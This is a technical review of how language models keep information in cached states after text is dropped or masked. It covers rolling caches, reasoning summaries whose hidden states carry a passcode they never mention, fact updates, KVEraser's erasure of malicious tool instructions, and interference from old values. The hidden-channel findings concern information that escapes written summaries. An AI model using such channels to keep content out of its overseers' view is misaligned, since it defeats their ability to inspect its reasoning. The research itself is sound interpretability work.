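Finally, the verdict may have been in the kept states without appearing in the model's answer, as with the badly worded events. The probe that detected whether a number was above 500 seems to support this, but the probe, rather than the model, might have computed that from traces of the first digit. A decisive test would use Li's prompts, drop the account role, and place the customer's request before the drop in one version and after it in the other.

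When the whole log was still visible, asking the model for verdicts in advance with the same kind of note lowered its accuracy on derived verdicts from 81.8 to 69.8 percent. For calculations with numerical results, the note raised accuracy from 40.1 to 93.8 percent while the source was visible, but the model still recovered none of the numbers once the source was gone.

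## Codes recovered after their text was dropped

In the register logs, the event that Cai and Cai kept in the cache always referred to the one they dropped. DeLise and Cromelin dropped text purely by age. Their models kept only the newest 512 positions, so a secret code at the start of a prompt eventually left the cache. The remaining text was filler about trees, roads and weather, followed by a question about the code. Some of the models still answered correctly.

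### A cache with room for 512 positions

The procedure works with any ordinary transformer and needs no extra training. The model processes the first 512 tokens, then the rest one at a time. Each new token attends to all 512 cached positions and to itself. The model then adds the new token's keys and values to the cache and drops the oldest position, without recomputing the states that remain.

For comparison, DeLise and Cromelin also gave each model only the last 512 tokens as fresh text, so it had the same words without the old states. In a third condition, the model read the full prompt.

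A typical prompt starts with "The secret code is: ER" and ends with "Question: What is the secret code? Answer:". The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible codes, each a single token, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The code varies from trial to trial, and after it leaves the cache, the remaining text doesn't state it. As with the donor pairs, accuracy clearly above 25 percent must therefore come from the stored states.

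### The farthest a code can travel

Information can cross more than 512 positions if it moves in stages, with one position reading the code and a later position reading from that one. Each stage takes a layer, so the number of layers limits how far the information can travel.

Let $R_\ell$ be the greatest distance from which a position can have received information after $\ell$ layers. Before any attention, a position holds only its own token, so $R_0 = 0$. If each position attends to $W$ positions including itself, the farthest one is $W-1$ steps back, and that one may already hold information from $R_\ell$ steps further back. This gives

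$$R_{\ell+1} = R_\ell + (W-1), \qquad R_L = L(W-1)$$

With a window of three positions and two layers, the limit is four steps back, or five positions in all, an example that Fu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models*, also use. With $W = 512$ and the 32 layers of Mistral-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, it is

$$32 \times 511 = 16{,}352$$

(The rolling cache lets each new token read 512 earlier positions instead of 511, which raises the limit slightly, to 16,384.)

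A model can't keep passing the code along forever, because a state's layer limits how many stages the state can reflect. Keeping old states in the cache does not remove this limit, however long ago the model computed them.

The practical range is probably much shorter. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that the range grows much more slowly with depth than the formula predicts and favours recent tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that it stays on the order of one window at any depth. One reason is that the signal is diluted at each stage. If every position along the way gives the previous carrier a weight of 0.2, the signal falls to 0.04 of its original strength after two stages and to 0.0003 after five. The other reason is that each layer only adds to a hidden state that already holds the position's own content.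 A head that attends almost entirely to one carrier would lose much less, so the range also depends on what a model has learned to attend to.

### Just out of reach

When the last token of the prompt could still attend to the code, all five models were right every time. When given the same 512 words as fresh text, without the code, they averaged 24.4 percent. DeLise and Cromelin then moved the code one position further back, so the last token could no longer attend to it. They also ran a version with a longer opening, "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:". The table gives the percentage of right answers.

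| Model | Short opening, last token cut off from the code | Long opening, last token cut off | Long opening, last nine tokens cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32 | 30 | near 25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47 | 35 | near 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 | 79 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 95 | 89 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100 | 98 | 96 |

The first two columns of results are a weak test of whether the filler holds the code, because only the final token has lost access to it. The other words of the question could still attend to the code directly, and the word "code" could have retrieved it and left a copy two or three positions before the end. With nine tokens cut off, this explanation mostly fails, because by a rough count only the first word of the question could still attend to the code. Mistral and Glimmer hardly got worse, so they probably had a copy in the filler.

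Dropping the oldest positions also removes the first tokens of the text, but their absence doesn't explain the Qwen models' sudden drop. Models give these tokens a large share of their attention, and *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes catastrophic losses when they are missing. However, they had already left the cache one position before the drop, when all five models were still at 100 percent.

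The longer opening also separates the code from the words that identify it. When the code was the oldest token in the final 512, those words had already been dropped. Processing the 512 tokens as fresh text led to the right answer only 40.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 95.8 percent for the rolling cache. Both versions included the code, but the cached one was computed just after the model had processed the words identifying it as the secret code, and the cached state apparently retained that information. The comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the code was the first token of the fresh text and models process first tokens unusually.

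### A definition far from its code

A harder test puts filler between the definition and the code. The prompt says the secret is the value immediately following a marker, such as "<Q3>". After 32 to 1,024 filler tokens, the marker appears, followed by the code and more filler. DeLise and Cromelin placed the code 32 to 256 positions before the start of the final 512. No word of the question could attend to the code, so any information about it had to pass through the filler.

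With gaps of up to 256 tokens, Glimmer was right 95.4 percent of the time and Mistral 54.2 percent. With gaps of 512 tokens or more, the definition was out of reach when the model read the code, and accuracy was 62.9 percent for Glimmer and 39.9 percent for Mistral. The other three models stayed close to chance, which was 25 percent. Mistral's 39.9 percent, measured over 1,200 trials, is clearly above chance.

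In the longest version, the definition is about 1,800 positions before the end of the prompt. That distance is roughly a tenth of the theoretical limit for 32 layers, and four stages would cover it. The decline therefore begins well below the architecture's limit.

It is less clear that the model retained the definition itself across the gap. The right answer is apparently the only one of the four candidates that occurs in the prompt, so a faint trace of having read "ER" would be enough to raise its score above the others, even if the model had lost the instruction about the marker. The drop from 95.4 to 62.9 percent shows that the definition helps when it is within reach, perhaps because the model then treats the code as worth retrieving later. A prompt with several markers, each followed by a different candidate, and a definition that names only one marker would test whether the instruction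 also survives a long gap.

These results look much stronger than those from the tests on ordinary conversations, where hidden copies made almost no difference. The scoring may be part of the reason, since the right code only has to score higher than three others. The prompt also describes the code as important and repeats the same phrase in the question.

### Why the carrier is still unknown

A correct answer shows that at least one of the 512 remaining positions holds information about the code. It could be in the filler just after the code, in a later full stop, or spread across many positions that each hold a little. DeLise and Cromelin measured only answers, so they can't distinguish these cases, and they point out that doing so would require intervening on the stored states. One way would be to replace the filler's states, one stretch at a time, with those from a run with a different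 code. The wrong answers also don't show that the information was gone.

The differences between models are also hard to interpret. Of the five, only Mistral and Glimmer have designs that include sliding-window attention, in which a layer reads only a recent stretch of the text. This could plausibly teach a model to pass information along. Fu and colleagues argue that a model trained with such windows must preserve information from old tokens in its upper layers, because it will lose access to the tokens themselves. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* cites earlier evidence that sliding windows improve long-term memorization for a similar reason.

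DeLise and Cromelin call the link only suggestive, which seems right. If the ranking of the five models were random, the two with sliding windows would take the first two places one time in ten. Size could also explain the ranking, because Glimmer is by far the largest model and the Qwen models are the smallest. Only the comparison between Mistral and Llama, which are nearly the same size, separates the two explanations, and those models also differ in many other ways.

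Glimmer also has little need to pass a code along in ordinary use. Three quarters of its layers attend to only the last 2,048 tokens, but the rest attend to the whole text, so it could attend directly to any code in these prompts. Fu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B and three other models predicted text less well as the text grew longer while the window stayed fixed. To settle the matter, DeLise and Cromelin propose training matched models on the same data, with and without a rolling cache, and comparing them on new codes and distances.

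### Summaries that outlive the reasoning

In the rolling-cache tests, the model has only hidden copies to work from once the code is gone. A model that compresses its own work also leaves a written summary, and the summary's hidden states may hold more information than its words. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model depends on this extra information.

Researchers trained reasoning models to divide their work into blocks and write a short summary after each one. When a summary is complete, the software deletes the block's cached states. The model then continues with the problem, the summaries so far and the block it is currently writing. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries about 194.

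In one problem, the model must find the sum of the tenth terms of all integer arithmetic sequences that start with 4 and contain both 24 and 34. In its first summary, it writes that the common difference must divide 20 and 30, which leaves 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model can use these written intermediate values without the working that produced them. But it writes the summary while it can still attend to the whole block, so the summary's states may also hold details that its words leave out.

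The training data leaves some room for this. Kontonis and colleagues had an independent language model judge how well the summaries used for training could replace their blocks, and the summaries scored an average of 7.47 out of 10.

### The same words without their old states

To separate the summaries' words from their states, Kontonis and colleagues let their trained Qwen3-8B write each summary as usual and then discarded the cache. They ran a new prefill over the problem and the summaries, without the deleted blocks. As with the deadline, recomputation kept the written copy but removed the hidden ones, so the states of the summaries no longer contained anything from the reasoning.

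Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, fell from 66.1 to 50.8 percent.

The two figures come from unequal numbers of attempts, 64 per problem for the normal mode and 8 for the recomputed one. That makes the second figure less precise, but not nearly enough to explain the drop. Treating every attempt as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.661 \times 0.339}{1920} + \frac{0.508 \times 0.492}{240}} \approx 0.034$$

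or 3.4 percentage points. The observed difference of 15.3 points is 4.5 times as large, and a 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 22 points. This covers only chance variation on these 30 problems and this one model. Other problems could show a larger or smaller effect.

Recomputing a summary does not change its words. After the first recomputation, though, the model continues from different states, so its next block and the summary of that block can differ from what it would have written otherwise. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from worse reasoning that led to worse summaries, although the missing states would still be the original cause.

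A more serious problem is that the model never trained on the recomputed states. During training, it computed each summary's states while the reasoning block was still visible, and it learned to use those states when processing later text. In the recomputed cache, the summaries follow one another with no reasoning between them. The model could do badly with such input even if the old states had held nothing useful. This effect can be large. For example, zeros in a prompt's upper layers did far more damage than neutral filler.

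Recomputed summaries are much closer to normal input than zeros are, because they are the model's ordinary states for readable text. A small result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that recomputation alone need not harm performance. When they hid an old record and recomputed all later states without it, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B still answered every question about the current situation correctly. But the questions were easy and the remaining text contained the answer, so a moderate loss of ability would not have shown up.

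So unfamiliar states may account for some of the 15.3 points, but no experiment measures how many. A model trained with recomputed summaries from the start would probably score above 50.8 percent, so 15.3 points is more of an upper limit on what the hidden information contributes. Kontonis and colleagues do not report a matched comparison with such a model. They explain that existing methods of this kind differ from theirs in data, training and software, and would have to be rebuilt for a fair comparison. An easier check would be to recompute each summary with an unrelated block in view, which would keep the layout familiar but remove the useful content.

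Even with their original states, the summaries do not fully replace the blocks. On AIME 2026, the summarising version of Qwen3-8B was right 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 percent for a version trained on the same solutions with nothing removed. Reinforcement learning then raised the summarising version's accuracy to 64.9 percent.

### A passcode that no summary mentions

The accuracy test doesn't show what the old states contained, so Kontonis and colleagues tested whether they can hold something specific that the written summaries omit. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of existing solutions to competition problems and left the summaries unchanged, so none mentioned it. They then ran the model over the text, cutting off access to each block after its summary, and trained a probe to read the five digits from the keys and values of one summary at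 a time.

The table gives the percentage of individual digits that the probe got right. Guessing would give 10 percent.

| Summary tested | Access to the passcode | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None, because it comes before the passcode | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Second | Could attend to the block that contains it | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Third | Block already hidden | 26.7 | 23.0 |

The probe was a small neural network, which can find patterns that a linear probe would miss. The signal is unlikely to be an artifact of the probe, because no passcode appeared in both the training and test examples, and the probe's accuracy stayed near chance on the first summary.

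The result for the second summary is strong evidence of hidden copies behind written text, because a probe could read about two thirds of the passcode's digits from a summary that was about something else. But the passcode had nothing to do with the problem, which limits what we can conclude from the test about the drop in accuracy. The test shows that the states pick up details from the block, but not that they hold the details the model needs or that the model uses them.

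The digits in the third summary must have passed through at least one other position, because that summary could not attend to the second block. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the digits passed through the chain of summaries, but there may be another route. In their setup for the Qwen3 models, the markers at the start and end of each block stay in the cache after the block's reasoning is removed. The end marker comes after the passcode, so its state could hold some of the digits, much as a period's state can hold information about the sentence before it. The third block could also have passed the digits on, since it can attend to the second summary and the third summary can attend to it.

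### From single digits to a whole code

An accuracy of 26.7 percent per digit is far above chance but recovers little of the passcode. On average, the probe gets 1.3 of the five digits right, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If its successes on the five digits are independent and equally likely, the chance of getting the whole code is

$$0.267^5 \approx 0.0014$$

or about 1 in 740. For Qwen3-32B it is $0.230^5 \approx 0.0006$, or about 1 in 1,550. Both are much better than the 1 in 100,000 from guessing, but useless for anyone who needs the code. Even from the second summary, which could attend to the passcode, the same calculation gives only 12 percent for the smaller model and 18 percent for the larger one.

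The true rates could be higher if the probe tends to get all five digits right in some texts and hardly any in others, but the published averages don't show whether it does. A better probe might also recover more. The model itself might not recover as much as a probe can. In the register logs, models could not report a three-digit number that a probe could partly read.

This test is much harder than the one with the rolling cache. Choosing among four codes takes two bits of information, while a five-digit passcode contains almost 17. Glimmer's 95 percent and the probe's 27 percent therefore don't show that one cache preserves more than the other.

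### Deeper layers and longer distances

For both models, the probe did better on the last layer than on the fourth:

| Layer | Qwen3-8B, second summary | Qwen3-8B, third summary | Qwen3-32B, second summary | Qwen3-32B, third summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 51.6 | 10.8 | 53.8 | 12.8 |
| Last | 64.9 | 26.5 | 68.7 | 22.4 |

By the fourth layer, the second summary holds much of the passcode, while the third holds almost none. The reach argument explains this difference. The fourth layer computes its keys and values from hidden states that have passed through three layers of attention. One layer is enough to bring the digits into the second summary. Bringing them into the third takes at least two, and the third can receive only what an intermediate position already holds at that depth.

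Kontonis and colleagues repeated the probe on a toy transformer with four layers and 810,000 parameters. Each of the model's texts had ten blocks, and each block had five random digits followed by a three-digit running sum. In the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 26.2 percent one block after the target, 21.4 percent two blocks after, and about 13 percent seven blocks after.

Kontonis and colleagues describe this as a signal that persists across seven hops. But the digits can't have moved seven times, because a key in the fourth layer can reflect at most three rounds of attention. They also didn't need to, because earlier summaries stay in the cache, and a summary seven blocks later can attend directly to the one written while the digits were still visible.

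The running sum makes the result at the longest distance harder to interpret. If the sum continues from block to block, every later total depends slightly on the hidden digits, and a probe could beat chance just by reading the written total. First-layer accuracy supports this explanation, because keys and values there reflect only the token itself, yet the probe reached 13.1 percent. Accuracy at seven blocks is no higher, so it is weak evidence for a hidden copy at that distance. The 26.2 percent at one block is much better evidence because it is twice the first-layer accuracy.

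In a blog post about the project, Kontonis and colleagues call the hidden channel "architecturally unavoidable". Their evidence is that the probe's accuracy on the toy model stayed between 17 and 19 percent during training while task accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent. This suggests that the leak doesn't grow as the model gets better at the task. But a model that is right 77 percent of the time has already learned a lot, including where to attend. To show that the leak comes from the architecture alone, they would need to run the same probe on the untrained model.

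## A fact replaced partway through a history

A history of events often has to keep both the old value and the new one, whereas in the cases so far the old value was an error to remove. If a deadline moves from 12 to 19 March, the report is due on 19 March, but someone may still ask for the original date. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of updating a cache and checked answers about both the current and the original values. In their tests, the old record and its replacement were both in the text from the start, so the cache was correct until someone changed it.

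### A number replaced, a unit still needed

One of their histories gives a duration of 12 hours and later changes the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. The current answer is "18 hours" and the historical answer is "12 hours", so the old record contains an outdated number and a unit that the current answer still needs.

Masking the whole old record made all eight models prefer the new answer to the old one more strongly. Yet six of them gave fewer complete answers. Masking only the old number kept all 60 current answers complete in every model. These are the counts for Qwen3-32B:

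| What the model can attend to | Complete current answers (of 60) | Complete historical answers (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 240 |
| Everything except the old record | 36 | 34 |
| Everything except the old number | 60 | 40 |

The preference is a difference between two log probabilities, so it can rise while answers get worse. In Qwen3-32B, masking the old record lowered the old answer's log probability by 8.21 and the new answer's by 0.86, compared with masking an equally long piece of irrelevant text. The preference therefore rose by 7.35, even though the new answer's probability typically fell to $e^{-0.86} \approx 0.42$ of its previous value. Recovery relies on the same kind of difference, which is another reason to count generated answers as well.

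The Qwen3 models mostly left out the unit or wrote only "units". In 103 of their 117 incomplete answers, the two Gemma models instead gave the right quantity first and then kept writing until they reached the token limit, so their near-zero scores are weak evidence of missing information.

Even when only the number was masked, Qwen3-32B answered only about 17 percent of the historical questions correctly. The later record confirms the old value in 20 of the 120 groups of histories, and those groups also make up 17 percent of the historical questions. The model may therefore have answered correctly only where it could read the value in the later record. As with the three-digit numbers in the register logs, the later states apparently held no number that the model could report.

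The later states held the unit in many cases. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the old record and recomputed everything after it, Qwen3-32B gave only 3 complete current answers out of 60. When they removed the record's cached states but kept the later ones, it gave 40. The remaining words are the same in both cases, so in most of those 40 answers the unit must have come from states the model computed while "hours" was still in the context.

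Masking only the replaced or deleted passages also works on longer texts. Qwen3.8-27B answered 853 questions about the revision history of Wikipedia articles, nearly all about past versions or changes. Its answers were complete 68.3 percent of the time with everything visible, 66.2 percent with only the replaced or deleted passages masked, and 14.1 percent with all older versions masked.

### Rebuilding later states and moving them

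Deleting a record and recomputing the rest changes the later states and also moves them to new positions. Zhou and colleagues separated these two effects with questions that require chaining several facts. In one example, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton. When asked who employs Abe Sapien's creator, the model should now answer "Pixar", or "Dark Horse Comics" if the question is about the records before the update.

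Masking the old creator record leaves "Dark Horse Comics" visible but hides the link from Abe Sapien to Mignola. The researchers started from this masked cache and either moved the later states together to close the gap or recomputed them in place with the old record hidden. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 600 current and 600 historical questions.

| | Qwen3-32B, current | Qwen3-32B, historical | Qwen3-4B, current | Qwen3-4B, historical | Llama-3.2-3B, current | Llama-3.2-3B, historical |
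|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 82.0 | 97.0 | 82.5 | 88.2 | 46.0 | 85.8 |
| Old records masked | 84.2 | 82.3 | 86.3 | 74.0 | 66.3 | 80.2 |
| Masked, later states moved | 82.5 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 74.0 | 66.8 | 81.3 |
| Masked, later states rebuilt | 95.7 | 44.8 | 93.7 | 32.7 | 69.7 | 60.3 |

In the last three rows, the model can attend to the same words. Moving the states changes little, so position does not explain the losses on historical questions. Rebuilding the states in place changes only their contents, yet it lowers Qwen3-32B's score on those questions by 37.5 points. The original states must therefore have held something about the old links that helped the model answer.

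Training knowledge doesn't explain the gap, although some of the old facts are true in the real world and Qwen3-32B could answer 41 percent of the historical questions without any history. On the 352 questions it got wrong without a history, it was right 79.8 percent of the time with the old records masked, compared with 35.8 percent when the researchers deleted the records and recomputed the text.

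After that recomputation, Qwen3-32B gave the current answer to 180 of the 600 historical questions, up from 29 with masking. With the old link gone from both the text and the states, the updated link is often the only complete path to an answer.

The old states that help with historical questions therefore interfere with current ones, at least in the two Qwen models. A system could keep both caches and choose between them by the wording of the question. Zhou and colleagues calculate that this would raise Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 88.5 percent with the best single cache to 95.1 percent, on a larger set that includes these questions. However, it would require storing the history twice, and it relies on questions saying explicitly when they are about the past, as they do in this test.

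### What the later states hold, and where

The later states seem to hold the link more than the name it leads to. In 520 of the 600 cases, the historical answer still appears somewhere in the visible text after masking, and Qwen3-32B got 93 percent of these right. In the other 80, the name appears only in a masked record, and the model's accuracy was 11 percent, down from 95 percent with everything visible. This resembles the direct pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, which could select a word in the text but could not produce one that was missing. However, masking also hides the last link of the chain in all 80 cases, so the missing name may not be the only reason for the drop.

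To narrow down the location, Zhou and colleagues copied some of the rebuilt states into the masked cache and left the rest as they were.

| Rebuilt states copied in | Qwen3-32B, historical answers right (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3 |
| First 30% after the first masked record | 83.7 |
| Random 30% | 75.2 |
| The 30% that changed most | 68.7 |
| All | 44.8 |

In the alias test, recomputing the 32 tokens after the edit was enough. Here, replacing the first 30 percent of the later states has no visible effect, so those states can't be the only ones that store the old links. They may still hold copies, since the model could read the links from other positions instead.

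The experiment also doesn't separate the states by layer or kind of token. The updates are a plausible location, because a model may attend to the old creator when processing "the creator is now Andrew Stanton", and the updates come last in these histories. Testing this would require replacing only the states at the updates.

### A note that repeats the old conclusion

In another task, a rule assigns a route to each of two zones. An early record gives the zone, a note states the route that follows from it, and an update then changes the zone. The note's conclusion is now out of date, as "The report is overdue" would be after someone moved the deadline. Zhou and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for the current route in 50 such histories.

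| Change to the cache | Right answers (of 50) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Old record masked | 46 |
| Old record and note masked | 50 |
| Old record masked, everything after it recomputed | 50 |

When a neutral note replaced the old conclusion, the model gave 49 right answers with the unchanged cache. So the written conclusion caused nearly all of the errors, but mostly when the record supporting it was also visible.

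Masking the note as well fixed the last four answers. Recomputing the later states also fixed them, even though the note still stated the old route, which suggests that the note's words alone were not enough to cause the errors. Because both changes fixed the same four answers, they can't show whether the old conclusion was in the note's states or somewhere after it.

Llama-3.2-3B depended more on the note. Masking the note alone raised its accuracy from 24 to 50 percent, while masking the old record alone did not help. Six other models answered every current question correctly under every condition.

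### Erasing a passage without recomputing what follows

The time needed to rebuild later states grows at least in proportion to the amount of text after the edit. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to get the same answers without changing those states. It replaces only the cached keys and values of the passage to be erased. A small add-on to the model computes the replacements from that passage and the text before it. The researchers train the add-on so that the model answers as it would if the passage had never been there.

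The replacements have to cancel what the later states still contain. In the deadline example, the question gives weight 0.2 to the source and 0.7 to "on", whose state is (8, 0). If the whole deadline statement should disappear, the question should receive nothing about either date. The source's replacement $v$ must then satisfy

$$0.2\,v + 0.7\,(8, 0) = (0, 0), \qquad v = (-28,\ 0)$$

A question with weights 0.3 and 0.6 would receive $0.3 \times (-28) + 0.6 \times 8 = -3.6$ in the first place, which overcorrects. No fixed value cancels the old states exactly for every question, so training has to find one that works well enough for the questions a user is likely to ask. (The real method can also change the weights, because it replaces the keys.)

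The main test hides two numbers with the same label in irrelevant text and erases the earlier one. With Qwen3-8B, the method gave nearly perfect answers at every length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Over that range, its running time grew by 29.6 percent, while the running time of full recomputation grew by a factor of 17.6. Recomputing 15 percent of the later text was not enough, whether that portion came just after the erased passage or at the end. Telling the model to ignore the passage was also unreliable.

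Li and colleagues then tested their method on erasing a misleading passage from new kinds of documents and malicious instructions from a new tool-selection test. It did better than the other shortcuts but worse than full recomputation, which took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the documents and 10.7 times as long on the tool test.

The method changes the model's answers without removing the information from the later states, a limit the researchers acknowledge. That may be good enough for a misleading search result, but it protects private data less well than recomputation, because a probe, or a question unlike those used in training, might still reveal the erased content. The researchers also tested only one erased passage at a time and assumed that the passage to erase had already been identified.

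### Old values from an up-to-date cache

A model can also return an old value after reading the whole text in order, with no changes to the cache. A fresh prefill of the same text distinguishes this error from one caused by stale states. It corrects the stale states, but it repeats this error because the first prefill was already fresh. Recovery can't measure this error because it scores a fresh prefill as complete success.

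Gemma 4 26B-A4B often answered with outdated values when Zhou and colleagues gave it long lists of facts and updates. With every record visible, it finished within the token limit but answered wrongly on 197 of 373 questions, and 176 of those answers were outdated values. Masking the old records raised its share of complete answers from 29.5 to 49.6 percent. Qwen3.8-27B rarely gave outdated values, and masking lowered its score from 90.1 to 80.4 percent, mainly because the model kept searching the records until it reached the token limit.

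Models usually adopt a single explicit correction, as they did with Li's appended corrections and in all 96 of Cai and Cai's trials. They have more trouble as the number of updates grows. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) borrowed a test from psychology for proactive interference, in which earlier material makes newer material harder to recall. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 labels, with 3 to 400 values for each, and asked for the last value of every label.

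Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. It fell more slowly in larger models, but the size of a model's context window made no significant difference. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the prompt's length constant. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right label, and telling the models to disregard those values barely helped.

Newer models usually return the current value when a history only replaces one value with another. In *When Context Changes*, GPT-4o returned one of a variable's 256 old values on 32 of 36 prompts, even after brief reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Harder histories still caused errors. After 2,048 logged exchanges of parcels or software builds, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though both got all 40 right when given the final state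 directly. Because these logs require the model to follow each item through many exchanges, the errors may come from tracking the items rather than from choosing an old value over a new one.

The evidence is mixed on which old value a model is most likely to return. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models and found a bias towards the first values. As updates accumulated, recall of the first values declined gradually, while recall of the latest values fell abruptly. In *When Context Changes*, by contrast, the most recent old values came back most often. Repeating an old value had a stronger effect than whether it came early or late. When an old value appeared again near the question, it made up at least 94.5 percent of the outdated answers in both models tested.

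### How an old value wins

When a model wrongly answers with an old value, the current value is still present in its hidden states. On such errors in Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe at the answer position gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent, compared with at most 6.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels.

*When Context Changes* traces much of the error to attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share of the attention going to all of the variable's values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers took 120 failed prompts and made a successful version of each by renaming the variable in its earlier assignments, leaving the values and their positions unchanged. Copying the old values' keys from the successful run into the failed one closed 49 percent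 of the gap between the two runs' answer scores. So the errors arose at least partly because the old values' keys matched the question too well.

A one-layer calculation in the paper shows how numbers alone can dilute the current value. If the current value has attention score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the current value's share of the attention they receive together is

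$$\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the current value scores 2 points higher than every old one. Its share of attention is 88 percent with one old value, 51 percent with seven and 10 percent with 64, but each of the 64 old values then gets only 1.4 percent. A model that picks the single strongest value would still answer correctly, so dilution can't fully explain the errors. For the model to answer wrongly, some old value has to score as high as the current one or appear more than once, which is why the measured shift in attention matters.

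Individual heads can favour either the right word or its competitor. Karim and colleagues found that removing one head in Gemma-2-2b helped the right word against its competitor, while removing another hurt it. *When Context Changes* reports that removing the heads that favoured old values in Pythia-160M corrected 38.4 percent of such errors, compared with 8.7 percent when random heads were removed from the same layers.

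Redirecting attention can correct many of these answers. The researchers raised the attention scores at the current value and lowered them at the old ones, in selected heads and only at the last position of the prompt. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 88.6 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 65.4 percent with a written reminder of the current value. In Qwen2.5-3B it rose from 16.5 to 95.2 percent, though the reminder did slightly better there. A simpler version with a fixed adjustment corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. Because the method requires the current value to be identified beforehand, it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical fix.

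### Interference that passes through later states

Even in an up-to-date cache, an old value can also interfere through the states that come after it. The multi-hop results roughly separate this effect from that of direct attention to the old records. With everything visible, Qwen3-32B answered 82.0 percent of questions about current values correctly. Blocking direct attention to the old records added 2.2 points, and rebuilding the later states added another 11.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocking direct attention added 20.3 points and rebuilding added only 3.3. Whether this kind of error comes mainly from the old records or from later states can therefore differ between models.

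*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) also found both routes. In eight of nine models, the old value still affected predictions after a later sentence corrected the original statement, and in most of them the effect passed through positions after that statement.

A misleading sentence gave the opposite result. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes "the deer" as the object of "hunted", then has to revise that reading at "ran". After reading such a sentence, models were more likely to treat the noun in a new sentence as an object. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the noun really was an object. In models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, replacing the states at "the deer" removed almost all of the effect.

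The state at "the deer" reflects a reading that the rest of the sentence rules out, but it isn't stale, because recomputing it from the text up to that point would give the same state.
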